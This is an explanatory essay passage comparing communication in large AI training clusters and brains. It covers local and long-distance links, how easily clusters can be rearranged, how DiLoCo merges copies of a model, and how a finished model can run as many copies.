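Large AI clusters and large brains have similar layouts. In both, most communication is local, and closely connected groups exchange much less over long distances. Meta's chips share partial results within a server and gradients between buildings, much as cortical neurons get most of their inputs from nearby and only a few from far away. Both have this layout because long links are slow or use a lot of resources, so a design that uses them sparingly can grow further.

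Clusters and brains are less alike in what their links carry. Gradients make up the largest long-distance flow in a cluster, and the chips exchange them only because they hold copies of the same model. Brains have no known equivalent. As far as we know, a synapse changes mainly in response to nearby activity, and long axons carry signals for the current task. The effects of delay also differ, since the latency wall limits how much training fits into a few months, while conduction delay limits how quickly a brain can respond.

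Clusters are much easier to rearrange than brains. Meta's scheduling software decides which chips work closely together for each job, and can drop a failed group of about 4,000 chips and add a replacement while training continues. Engineers can also change the software to split the work in a faster way, as Fernandez and colleagues did to gain 53%. An adult brain can strengthen or weaken its connections, but it can't reroute the corpus callosum. Any estimate of the limits on clusters therefore holds only until someone finds a better arrangement.

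The ability to copy models makes an even larger difference. Two people who learn different things can't average their synapses, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in the other. They have to use language, which carries perhaps 10 useful bits per second. In DiLoCo, groups of chips start with copies of the same model, so every parameter has a counterpart in the other copies, and the groups can merge what they learn directly at billions of bits per second.

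A developer can also copy a finished model to as many machines as it can afford, and the copies don't need to communicate unless they are working together. Limits on training therefore restrict how capable one model can become by training on more computation, but not how much total work its copies can do. Running more copies may still not solve a problem that is too hard for any one of them.
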